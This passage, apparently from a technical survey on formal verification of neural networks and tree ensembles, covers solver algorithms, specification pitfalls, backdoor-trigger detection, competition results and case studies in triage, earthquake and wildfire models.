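Some failures don't show up in any single decision. Suppose that the triage classifier admits one patient and sends home another who has the same oxygen deficit and a faster heart. Either decision might be defensible alone, but together they make no medical sense. The query needs two inputs:

$$\exists x,x'\in D:\ x_1'=x_1\;\wedge\;x_2'\ge x_2\;\wedge\;f(x)=\text{admit}\;\wedge\;f(x')=\text{home}.$$

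The classifier violates monotonicity, the requirement that a worse reading never lead to a less cautious label. We can find a counterexample by hand here. A patient with $x_1=0.3$ and $x_2=0$ scores 0.3 and is admitted, but raising $x_2$ to 0.4 lowers the score to 0.1, and the patient is sent home.

Fairness rules have the same structure. Bollig's example is a loan decision that should not depend on gender or ethnicity. The solver searches for two applicants who differ only in those features and get different decisions.

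To check such a rule, researchers put two copies of the classifier into one formula, each with its own variables. *CertiFair* (2022) does this with a "product network" that takes a pair of inputs and returns a pair of outputs, so an ordinary verifier can search for an unfair pair. For tree ensembles, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an SMT formula whose solutions are exactly the pairs that violate fairness. The second copy makes the formula larger but does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that proving monotonicity or counterfactual fairness for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so deciding whether a violating pair exists is NP-complete, as it is for a single bad input.

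The tools have been slower to support these queries. According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output, so people merged two copies of the network into a single file. The solver then analysed a merged network that nobody would deploy, and it couldn't reuse what it deduced about one copy for the other. Version 2.0 lets engineers declare a second network as equal to the first.

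A rule about pairs of patients is useful in practice because nobody has to say which patients are actually ill. But a classifier that sends everyone home satisfies both monotonicity and fairness rules, so such rules can only supplement a rule that forbids the catastrophic label itself.

### Hidden triggers

In a poisoning attack, someone slips doctored examples into the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, later forces a label of the attacker's choice. Sun, Usman and colleagues, in *VPN*, describe a traffic-sign classifier that reads a sign as "turn right" whenever the Firefox logo appears in the corner. Their formula for a successful attack is

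$$\exists p,t\ \ \forall x\in T:\ f(p(x))=t,$$

where $p$ places the trigger on an image, $t$ is the target label, and $T$ is a finite set of test images that the classifier labels correctly. The same trigger has to work on all of them, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack succeeds if it fools the classifier on one image. A relaxed version allows $k$ images to escape.

Because $T$ is finite, the "for all" can be written as a long "and", with one condition per image. If $T$ were a continuous region of images, a single trigger would have to work on infinitely many inputs, and VNN-LIB queries have no "for all" to express that.

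Sun and colleagues' algorithm takes one image, one position for a small square and one label at a time, and uses a solver to look for pixel values in the square that produce the label. It then runs the classifier with those values on the rest of $T$. If too many of those images don't receive the label, it excludes that exact set of values and runs the solver again. Once more than $k$ images have yielded no trigger, it reports that the classifier is not poisoned.

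This last verdict can be wrong because the algorithm treats a search that runs out of time as if no trigger existed. It needs a time limit, which was 30 minutes in the experiments on handwritten digits, because a $3\times 3$ square of grey pixels with 256 levels has about $5\times 10^{21}$ settings, and forbidding them one at a time barely reduces the search. The verdict is a proof only if the solver returned UNSAT in all the searches behind it. Even then, it covers only square triggers of the chosen size, in a fixed position, on the images in $T$.

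The digit experiments used 16 images and $k=15$, so a trigger had to work on only one image. Every classifier meets this condition, because any image's own pixels can serve as the trigger and its own label as the target. The formula alone therefore did not guarantee a real backdoor, but wider tests by Sun and colleagues showed that the solver had found real ones. The four triggers they report forced the target label on 94.7% to 96.7% of images for the network in which the solver had found them. On two larger networks with the same poison, the rate ranged from 39.9% to 81.1%.

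### Why local robustness is a different question

Most research on verifying classifiers concerns local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it for an input $x$ and a distance $\epsilon$ as

$$\forall x':\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x').$$

One explanation for the popularity of robustness is that it is hard to say what an image classifier should do. Robustness needs only an example and a distance, so it can be defined for any classifier.

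Local robustness is formally a special case of a conditionally forbidden label, and Leino and colleagues write it as a safe-ordering constraint. But the required label is whatever the classifier outputs at $x$, so a fire detector that misses a fire at $x$ and at every nearby input is locally robust there. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) avoids this by requiring the correct label throughout the neighbourhood, which works only for labelled examples.

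Coverage is also poor. Suppose a classifier has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and is robust to changes of up to 0.01 in every input around each of 100 examples. Those neighbourhoods fill at most about one part in $10^{15}$ of the input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) studies global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs across a whole region, but global robustness still doesn't determine which label is right.

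Local robustness also forbids label changes that do little harm. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, checked two small networks that detect faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. Each network reports either no fault or a fault at one of three urgency levels. In one counterexample, noise changed a fault from the lowest urgency to the middle one, but the ground station would still have learned of it. When the researchers counted only changes between "fault" and "no fault", all the results improved. This count is much closer to a check for a named failure event.

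### The truth is not a variable

A hospital fears that a critically ill patient will be sent home. The triage classifier has variables for the readings, the hidden units and the score, but none for whether the patient is critically ill. The formula has to use a measurable condition instead, such as $x_1\ge 0.8$.

This is the main difficulty in writing specifications, and it is worst for images. Bollig points out that a formula that defines which pictures show a dog would be incredibly hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Specifications are hardest to write for the tasks where classifiers are most useful, because the correct answer in those tasks is hard to define.

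As with the larger set of forbidden pairs $K'$ described earlier, a proxy that is too broad is safer than one that is too narrow, because the certificate does not cover critically ill patients whom the proxy misses. The extra breadth leads to needless admissions and harmless counterexamples, such as a healthy patient whose reading is above 0.8 because the clip has slipped off a finger.

For images, researchers have tried learning the proxy. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that a driving network never suggests steering sharply left when the road bends sharply right. They considered it practically impossible to express "bends right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second network to recognise such roads. They then used the solver to search for an input that the second network classifies as such a road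 and for which the driving network suggests steering sharply left.

The proof then omits every bend that the second network fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such an omission $\gamma$ and claim a guarantee with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the driving network is also safe on the training examples. Because $\gamma$ is measured over all images, it can be much smaller than the share of bends omitted. If 10% of images show a bend and the second network misses 5% of those, $\gamma$ is only 0.5%, but the proof leaves out one bend in twenty. Estimating $\gamma$ also requires labelled samples, so the estimate has the same limits as random testing. The method failed altogether for some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, which the second network recognised little better than chance.

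*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also puts neural networks into specifications, acknowledges that the guarantee is only as reliable as the network in the specification. Such a network is still useful when recognising the property is easier than the classifier's own task, but if it is equally hard, the proof shows only that two fallible networks agree.

### Regions that are empty, too wide or too narrow

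Suppose an engineer records the oxygen deficit as a percentage and writes $x_1\ge 80$ where the classifier expects $x_1\ge 0.8$. The region also requires $x_1\le 1$, so it contains no inputs and the specification is vacuously true. The solver returns UNSAT at once, and would do so for any classifier.

Hardware engineers have known about this problem for decades. The standard example, repeated in *LASA* (2025), is the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system that never sends a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity.

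The corresponding check for a classifier takes little effort. Before running the real query, the engineer removes the classifier from the formula and asks whether any input satisfies $x\in D\wedge P(x)$. The answer should be SAT. It also helps to put the classifier back, remove $P$, and ask whether any input in $D$ can produce the forbidden output. The triage score never falls below $-0.3$, so if someone typed $s<-0.5$ as the condition for "home", the real query would be UNSAT even though the region contains many patients.

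Rules can also contradict one another. Leino and colleagues give an example in which one rule requires $y_0<y_1$ for $x\le 0.5$ and another requires $y_1<y_0$ for $x\ge 0.5$. No classifier can satisfy both at $x=0.5$. A solver can detect the contradiction from the rules alone, before anyone trains a classifier.

A region that is too wide contains inputs that can't occur. If a triage classifier reads systolic and diastolic blood pressure and the specification gives each a separate range, the region may include patients whose diastolic pressure is higher than their systolic pressure. Adding the constraint that diastolic pressure can't exceed systolic pressure removes them. Unrealistic images are harder to exclude. Cheng and colleagues report that when they let every pixel range freely from 0 to 1, the solver always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as too unlike real camera images,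 such as images without any texture. An UNSAT result over such a region would still be valid, but the engineer may never get one.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the solver may return UNSAT while real cases lie outside the region, as happened with thinner smoke in the toy fire detector example. A region can also shrink without anyone editing the specification. Alberti and colleagues warn that software often rescales inputs before they reach the network, and that VNN-LIB queries don't record this step. Suppose the triage software computes $x_1$ from the oxygen saturation $S$, in per cent, as $(100-S)/25$. Then $x_1\ge 0.8$ means a saturation of 80% or less. If an update replaces 25 with 40 but leaves the network and the query unchanged, the same constraint covers only saturations of 68% or less. A patient at 80% then has $x_1=0.5$ and is no longer covered by the certificate.

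A region can include inputs that cannot occur and still omit some that can. The satellite networks read histograms that a separate program computes from sensor data, and no tool could compute which histograms a given amount of noise might produce. Longuet and colleagues therefore added noise to each recording ten times and used the range from the lowest to the highest value of each bar. They state that this range may miss histograms that real noise would produce and include others that it could not. They judged the range a good approximation based on experiments, but the solver's proof applies only to the range, not to the noise itself.

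They also looked for larger regions in which the network always recognises a particular class, adjusting each region's limits until the proof succeeded. For faults of the lowest urgency in one category, the final region excluded 30 of the known examples, or 11%. For several other classes they found no region that worked. Adjusting the region is legitimate if the aim is to learn where a classifier can be trusted. To rule out a catastrophic failure, however, someone should set the region before the solver runs, because the failure may occur in the excluded cases.

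## How a solver proves that the failure cannot occur

For a ReLU network, a solver can reach an UNSAT result, which covers infinitely many inputs, in a finite number of steps. It can work through the combinations of active and inactive units, each of which makes the network linear, and show that none allows the failure.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

The simplest version of the procedure has four steps:

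1. Write a linear equation for the weighted sum $z_i$ that enters each ReLU unit, and one for each score. Add the inequalities that define the input region and the failure.
2. Choose a case, active or inactive, for every unit. This replaces its ReLU with linear constraints.
3. Check whether any assignment satisfies all these equations and inequalities. If one does, it includes an input that causes the failure, and the verdict is SAT.
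4. Otherwise, choose another combination of cases and repeat step 3. If no combination has a solution, the verdict is UNSAT.

Step 3 is a linear feasibility problem. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, gives every variable a starting value and then corrects violations one at a time. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the method moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. If no other variable can move in the direction needed, the constraints contradict each other and this combination of cases is impossible.

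Each check is fast, but a network with 300 units, like those in ACAS Xu, has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times 10^{90}$. Solvers therefore try to eliminate cases before splitting. They compute a range for each $z_i$ from the ranges of the inputs. If that range is entirely positive, the unit is active on the whole region and the solver can skip the inactive case. If it is entirely negative, the unit is always inactive.

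### Solving the triage query by hand

The triage query asks whether the made-up classifier can send home ($s<0.2$) a patient whose oxygen deficit $x_1$ is at least 0.8. With $x_2$ as the heart-rate excess, and both inputs between 0 and 1, the classifier computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-0.5x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-0.5),\qquad s=h_1-0.6h_2.$$

The first unit's input, $x_1-0.5x_2$, is smallest at $x_1=0.8$, $x_2=1$, where it equals 0.3. The first unit is therefore always active, and $h_1=x_1-0.5x_2$. The second unit's input, $x_2-0.5$, runs from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, so that unit needs two cases.

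If $x_2\le 0.5$, the second unit is inactive and

$$s=x_1-0.5x_2\ge 0.8-0.25=0.55.$$

This contradicts $s<0.2$, so there is no failure here.

If $x_2>0.5$, the second unit is active and

$$s=x_1-0.5x_2-0.6(x_2-0.5)=x_1-1.1x_2+0.3.$$

At $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=1$, this expression equals 0, which is below 0.2, so the solver returns SAT. The counterexample is a patient with a severe oxygen deficit and the fastest heart rate on the scale. Running the classifier on these readings gives $h_1=0.3$, $h_2=0.5$ and $s=0$, which confirms the failure.

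A solver stops at the first counterexample, but here we can find them all. The classifier fails wherever $x_2>(x_1+0.1)/1.1$, a triangle that covers one eleventh of the region.

The same two cases produce a proof if the region includes only patients with $x_2\le 0.8$. The first case is still impossible, and in the second $s$ is at least $0.8-0.88+0.3=0.22$, so the solver returns UNSAT. However, this smaller region excludes the patients whom the classifier sends home, so the proof does not cover them.

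### Splitting a unit only when necessary

An SMT solver normally has two parts, in a design called DPLL(T). A SAT engine handles the "and", "or" and "not" in the formula and decides which cases to try, and a theory solver checks whether the arithmetic in the current case is consistent. If we write each ReLU as an "or" between its two cases, the SAT engine may have to try every combination of cases. Katz and colleagues observed that general-purpose solvers get stuck this way.

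The Reluplex algorithm handles ReLUs inside the theory solver. It represents each unit by two variables, its input $z$ and its output $h$. The simplex method lets a variable leave its range temporarily, and Reluplex also lets a pair temporarily violate $h=\max(0,z)$. It then corrects the pair by changing $z$ or $h$.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose two units compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ and whose output $y$ is their sum. The query is whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at zero, so $y$ is too small and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 too, which makes $x=0.5$. The second unit's input becomes $-0.5$, and its output is correctly zero. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex returns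 SAT without any splits.

Corrections can repeat in a loop, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases after trying to correct it five times. Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which often determines the case for other units too. After splitting about 10% of the units in an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex often had no undetermined units left.

Contradictions also let the solver skip cases. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. The contradiction does not depend on splits six to eight, so the solver can undo them without trying their other cases.

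Two of the properties forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex needed an average of about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network to check one, and about 570 splits and 5 minutes to check the other. For each of the ten properties that the team checked, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged about 70 or less across networks. The split counts are tiny compared with $2^{300}$, though nothing guarantees that another network will need so few.

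*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, outlines a similar procedure used by Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou first solves the linear constraints and ignores the rule $h=\max(0,z)$. Ignoring a rule can only add solutions, so if the linear constraints have none, neither does the full query. If Marabou finds a solution that obeys every ReLU, the verdict is SAT. If the solution violates a ReLU, Marabou splits the query into cases, either by a unit's state or by dividing a variable's range in two, and repeats the process for each case.

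### Why no known method is always fast

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in NP. The failure query is in NP because we can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

To show that the query is as hard as any problem in NP, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to make every clause true at once. In the translation, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not $c$" becomes $1-c$. A clause with entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$ becomes

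$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)),$$

which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network's output is the sum of these values over all $n$ clauses. It can equal $n$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

One gap remains because the network's inputs are real numbers and could take values such as 0.5. The full proof closes it by adding a few ReLU units and a condition on their output, which together force each input to be very close to 0 or 1.

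A method that quickly answered every query about ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

The result also explains why certificates are harder to obtain than counterexamples. The input that causes the failure is always a short proof of a SAT verdict, but a proof of an UNSAT verdict may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

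Networks built from 3-SAT formulas are artificial, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. But the artificial networks are useful for testing verifiers because their designer knows the correct verdict in advance. VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, includes 100 of them, half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable.

### Bounding the score

$\alpha,\beta$-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which won VNN-COMP in 2026, computes a lower bound on how far the network stays from the failure. If the bound is positive, no input in the region causes the failure. The tool mostly avoids solving linear feasibility problems.

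The tightness of the bound matters a great deal. A different score built from the same two triage units, $t=h_1+0.6h_2$, has a true minimum of 0.55 when $x_1\ge 0.8$. Bounding each unit separately gives only $t\ge 0.3$, because $h_1$ is at least 0.3 and $h_2$ is at least 0. The units can't both reach those minimums at once, since $h_1$ is 0.3 only when $x_2=1$, where $h_2$ is 0.5.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The second unit can be active or inactive, so we replace it with a straight line that never lies above it, $h_2\ge\alpha(x_2-0.5)$. This is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting gives

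$$t\ge x_1-0.3\alpha+(0.6\alpha-0.5)\,x_2.$$

With $\alpha=0$ the bound is 0.3, and with $\alpha=1$ it is 0.5. With $\alpha=5/6$, $x_2$ drops out and the bound is 0.55, the exact minimum. We needed no split. The tool searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the bound.

In a large network, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true value. If the bound is too weak to exclude the failure, the tool splits a unit into its two cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. The $\beta$ in the name refers to a way of including the split conditions in the bounds. The arithmetic is easy to run in parallel, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at once.

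Results from the 2026 competition suggest that solvers can find most counterexamples without splitting but need it for most proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searched for counterexamples and then computed bounds without splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it returned SAT on 1,007 queries, compared with 1,182 for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, but UNSAT on only 544, compared with 1,982.

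Branch and bound and SMT solving both split units, but when an SMT solver reaches a contradiction, it can record the cause as a new rule, such as "units 4, 9 and 30 are never all active", and apply it everywhere else in the search. Basic branch and bound closes the branch without recording a rule. SMT solvers also accept any combination of "and" and "or" in the failure condition, whereas bounding works best when there is a single number to bound.

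*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) avoids this last limitation by translating a complicated output condition into a few extra ReLU layers and attaching them to the network. The verifier then only has to determine the sign of one new output. On 8,870 queries, this approach clearly outperformed earlier encodings written for particular conditions.

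The two families are also merging. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, uses the DPLL(T) design of an SMT solver, including rules learned from contradictions, but its theory solver relies on bounds. For an engineer who has specified a failure event, the choice between families mainly affects speed, because an UNSAT verdict from any sound verifier gives the same guarantee.

### Encoding trees

A decision tree is a set of cases, so it translates directly into a formula. Each test becomes an if-then-else term, written $\mathrm{If}(\text{condition},\text{value if true},\text{value if false})$, with the tests below it nested inside. The ensemble's score is the sum of the outermost terms, one per tree.

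*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* works through a small example. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground towards a riverbank or other open face after an earthquake has liquefied the soil. Let $g$ be the depth of the groundwater in metres, $\ell$ the distance to the open face in kilometres, and $p$ the peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking, as a multiple of gravity. Two trees compute

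$$h_1=\mathrm{If}\big(g<2.5,\;\mathrm{If}(p<0.42,\,0.3,\,0.5),\;\mathrm{If}(p<0.42,\,-0.1,\,0.05)\big),$$
$$h_2=\mathrm{If}(\ell<1.0,\;0.2,\;-0.3),$$

and the model predicts spreading if $h_1+h_2>0$. The query asks whether it can do so when $g>5$. The condition $g>5$ rules out the first half of $h_1$, which leaves $-0.1$ or $0.05$. With $p\ge 0.42$ and $\ell<1.0$, the total is $0.05+0.2=0.25$. The verdict is SAT, with $g=5.5$, $\ell=0.5$ and $p=0.45$ as one counterexample.

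Two details can make the translation of a real model incorrect. Software for boosted trees stores a constant starting score separately from the trees, and leaving it out of the formula shifts every prediction. The software also rounds numbers to 32 bits, whereas the solver uses exact values, so the thresholds in the formula need the same rounding.

If the trees vote for labels, an encoding can avoid arithmetic. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, expresses the tests, the votes and the vote count in true-or-false logic, which a plain SAT solver can handle. Such an encoding must explicitly include facts that follow automatically from arithmetic, such as that a pulse below 100 is also below 120. Gisolfi reports large speedups over related methods for tree ensembles.

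### Four rules for an earthquake model

The lateral-spreading study shows the whole procedure on real data. Its author trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, 42% of which had spread. Each model predicts spreading from groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open face, slope and peak ground acceleration. The Z3 solver then checked four rules:

- **A.** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model does not predict spreading.
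- **B.** Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C.** More than 2.5 km from an open face, with acceleration below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading.
- **D.** The model obeys rule C at least where the slope is also below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. The input region covers the observed range of each feature and includes all but two of the sites.

One type of model was XGBoost, a popular kind of boosted tree ensemble, here with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. The other was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate step-shaped curve for each feature and further terms for pairs of features. Some versions had monotone constraints, which are training settings that force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* reports these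 verdicts:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, constraints on three features | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3% |
| EBM, no constraints | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1% |
| EBM, constraint on shaking only | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5% |
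| EBM, constraints on all four features | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

Some violations were serious. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 m, the unconstrained XGBoost model gave a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP, a common method for explaining individual predictions, ranked groundwater as the least important of the four features at that site, so an engineer reading the explanation would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The model also violated rule A at every other depth threshold tried, from 3 m to 6 m.

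Other violations were marginal. The most constrained EBM broke rule A by predicting a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m. Monotone constraints cannot rule this out, because they control which way a prediction moves but not whether it crosses 50%.

Z3 took 0.19 seconds to find a violation of rule C that a grid test missed. The grid had 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points in total, and took 184 seconds to check. The failing inputs lie on almost flat ground, in a band only 5 m wide between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the open face. The narrow band also makes the violation less alarming, since a rule that began at 2.51 km would apparently have held for this model.

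Rule B compares two inputs, so its formula contains two copies of the ensemble, and proving it for the constrained XGBoost model took Z3 480 seconds. Checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total, and this is sufficient because if no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall either. A tree that fails this check does not show that the ensemble violates rule B, because the other trees can offset its fall. EBMs have larger formulas, and one query about rule C took 22 minutes.

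The study compared 33 versions of the models. Those without constraints had accuracies of 74% to 84%, and those with constraints 67% to 71%. This gap comes from monotone constraints, which restrict the model everywhere, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by obeying all four rules. For example, forcing the answer "no spreading" where rule C applies would hardly change the accuracy, because only four of the 7,291 sites meet its conditions.

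Rules A, C and D also forbid only false alarms, the less dangerous error, and no rule requires the model to predict spreading anywhere. A model that always predicted "no spreading" would satisfy all four rules and be right at about 58% of the sites. If the catastrophic failure is to miss spreading under a building, an engineer would need a rule that requires the model to predict spreading in specified conditions.

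### Who checks the solver

Verifiers are large programs and contain errors. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner had one such case, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its code for writing counterexamples. The list does not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

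A false UNSAT verdict is especially hard to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They discover the error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One set of queries, SoundnessBench, addresses this by including counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find.

Trust is a more pressing question for the second-place tool, Vibecheck, because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck returned 1,947 UNSAT verdicts and is not on the list of tools with incorrect results. That is a good record, but it is a test result and does not prove that the tool's verdicts are always correct.

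The alternative is to check each proof. Marabou can export its reasoning as a tree with the query at the root, the splits at the branches, and a short proof of impossibility at the end of each branch. Each of these short proofs is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists.

The triage query with $x_2\le 0.8$ shows how the multipliers work. When both units are active, the network's equations are

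$$x_1-0.5x_2-h_1=0,\qquad x_2-0.5-h_2=0,\qquad h_1-0.6h_2-s=0.$$

Multiply them by $1$, $-0.6$ and $1$ and add the results:

$$x_1-1.1x_2+0.3-s=0.$$

But when $x_1\ge 0.8$, $x_2\le 0.8$ and $s<0.2$, the left side is greater than 0.02, so it cannot be zero. When the second unit is inactive, the multipliers $1$, $0$ and $1$ also produce a contradiction. A solver may take a long time to find suitable multipliers, but checking them requires only additions and multiplications. A checker also has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole region and that the first unit is always active.

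An earlier checker for Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so some of the doubts about the solver also applied to the checker. In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a system that uses exact arithmetic and lets a programmer both run a program and prove theorems about it. They proved that whenever their checker accepts a proof of UNSAT, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. On average, the new checker took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking.

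That is a modest burden for ruling out a catastrophic failure, which an engineer may need to do only once per version of the classifier. However, the guarantee assumes that the constraints at the root are correct. If someone copied a weight incorrectly or wrote the wrong threshold, the checker will still accept a valid proof, but the proof will be about a different network.

Rounding in the deployed network can also cause a mismatch, and the competition's organisers had to allow for it in 2026. If a tool's counterexample missed the output condition by up to 0.0001 when they ran the network, they did not penalise the tool, but they also did not count the counterexample as evidence against another tool's UNSAT verdict. An engineer can guard against small rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger property, such as $s\ge 0.21$ when the requirement is $s\ge 0.2$.

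Most users still have to trust the solver. VNN-COMP does not require proofs for UNSAT verdicts, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

### How large a network can be

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of queries. By 2026 the competition had grown to 13 tools and 30 sets. Its main track had 3,373 queries, and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%) within time limits that were often only a minute or two.

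That percentage depends on which queries the participants chose to submit, and the size of a network is a poor guide to its difficulty. These are some of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
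| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable across wide ranges of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same for tiny changes to one image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same for tiny changes to one image |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a limit across a whole square |
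| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when some or all pixels of one image change |

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has less than half as many parameters as Redwood's injury classifier. Its inclusion in the table means that someone posed queries about it, and some of these allow only one pixel to change. The lattice networks are also easier to verify than other networks of their size, because most of their weights are zero.

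Even the best tools still time out on some queries about small changes to one image. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with methods intended to make verification easier and ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on 60,000 queries about them. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 5% of all queries timed out, as did 14% of those about one of the networks.

A named failure event usually covers a wide region of inputs, such as every patient with a severe oxygen deficit. In the competition, the queries that cover wide regions involve networks with only a few inputs, while the queries for large image classifiers cover only inputs close to a single image. A triage classifier that reads ten vital signs is much closer to the first group, while a smoke detector that reads camera images belongs with the second. No result in the competition suggests that a solver could check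 the smoke detector on every image of a fire.

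## What certification has found in real classifiers

A solver can check an image classifier on one recorded scene while a few properties of the fire in it vary, but it can't yet check every picture of a fire. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) ran this single-scene check on an airborne wildfire detector. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) checked only the last layer of each of several classifiers that screen text for harmful content. Both teams found failures. Those in the wildfire study are images that an engineer can look at, but those in the text study are lists of numbers that may not correspond to any text.

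### An airborne wildfire detector

The wildfire detector comes from a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. The project's first paper, *veriFIRE* (2022), described ongoing work on a system with two neural networks. An infrared sensor on an aircraft films the ground, the first network picks out suspicious spots, and the second decides whether each spot is a fire. In 2026, Refaeli and colleagues described the system as under consideration for use on aircraft in one passage and as already deployed in another.

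The verification covers only the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. Its input is 1,250 numbers, a crop of 25 by 25 pixels from each of two consecutive frames, one from before the fire started and one showing the same spot now. The network returns a score, and the system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the first network fails to flag a spot, the second never receives it, so a proof about the second network cannot rule out that kind of miss.

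The team trains and evaluates the network on simulated fires. A simulator takes a real infrared recording without a fire and adds a fire pattern to the later frame. If $b^{(1)}$ and $b^{(2)}$ are the two background frames, $t$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is its strength, the network's input is

$$x(\alpha)=\big(b^{(1)},\;b^{(2)}+\alpha t\big).$$

For a fixed background and pattern, the single number $\alpha$ therefore determines all 1,250 inputs, which makes the verification problem much smaller.

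### A stronger fire should not lower the score

The first requirement is that the score should not fall when the same fire burns more strongly against the same background. It resembles the rule in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* that stronger shaking must not lower the predicted risk. Verifiers accept limits on a network's inputs and outputs, but they have no built-in notion of a stronger fire. Refaeli and colleagues therefore put an extra layer in front of the network:

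$$L(s)=b+s\,\tilde t.$$

Here $b$ contains both background frames, and $\tilde t$ contains the fire pattern in the later frame and zeros in the earlier one. The background supplies the layer's constants and the pattern supplies its weights. The combined network $f(L(s))$ has one input, the strength $s$. The team runs it once at $s=1$ to get a baseline score, and then asks the verifier whether any stronger fire scores lower:

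$$\exists s\in[1,2]:\ f(L(s))<f(L(1)).$$

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) had already added layers for changes in rotation, brightness and colour, so that existing verifiers could check classifiers of digits, photographs and traffic signs against these changes.

A made-up detector shows how a stronger fire can lower the score. It reads two pixels of the later frame, a centre pixel $p$ and a neighbour $q$, and computes

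$$f=\max(0,\,p)-3\max(0,\;q-0.4).$$

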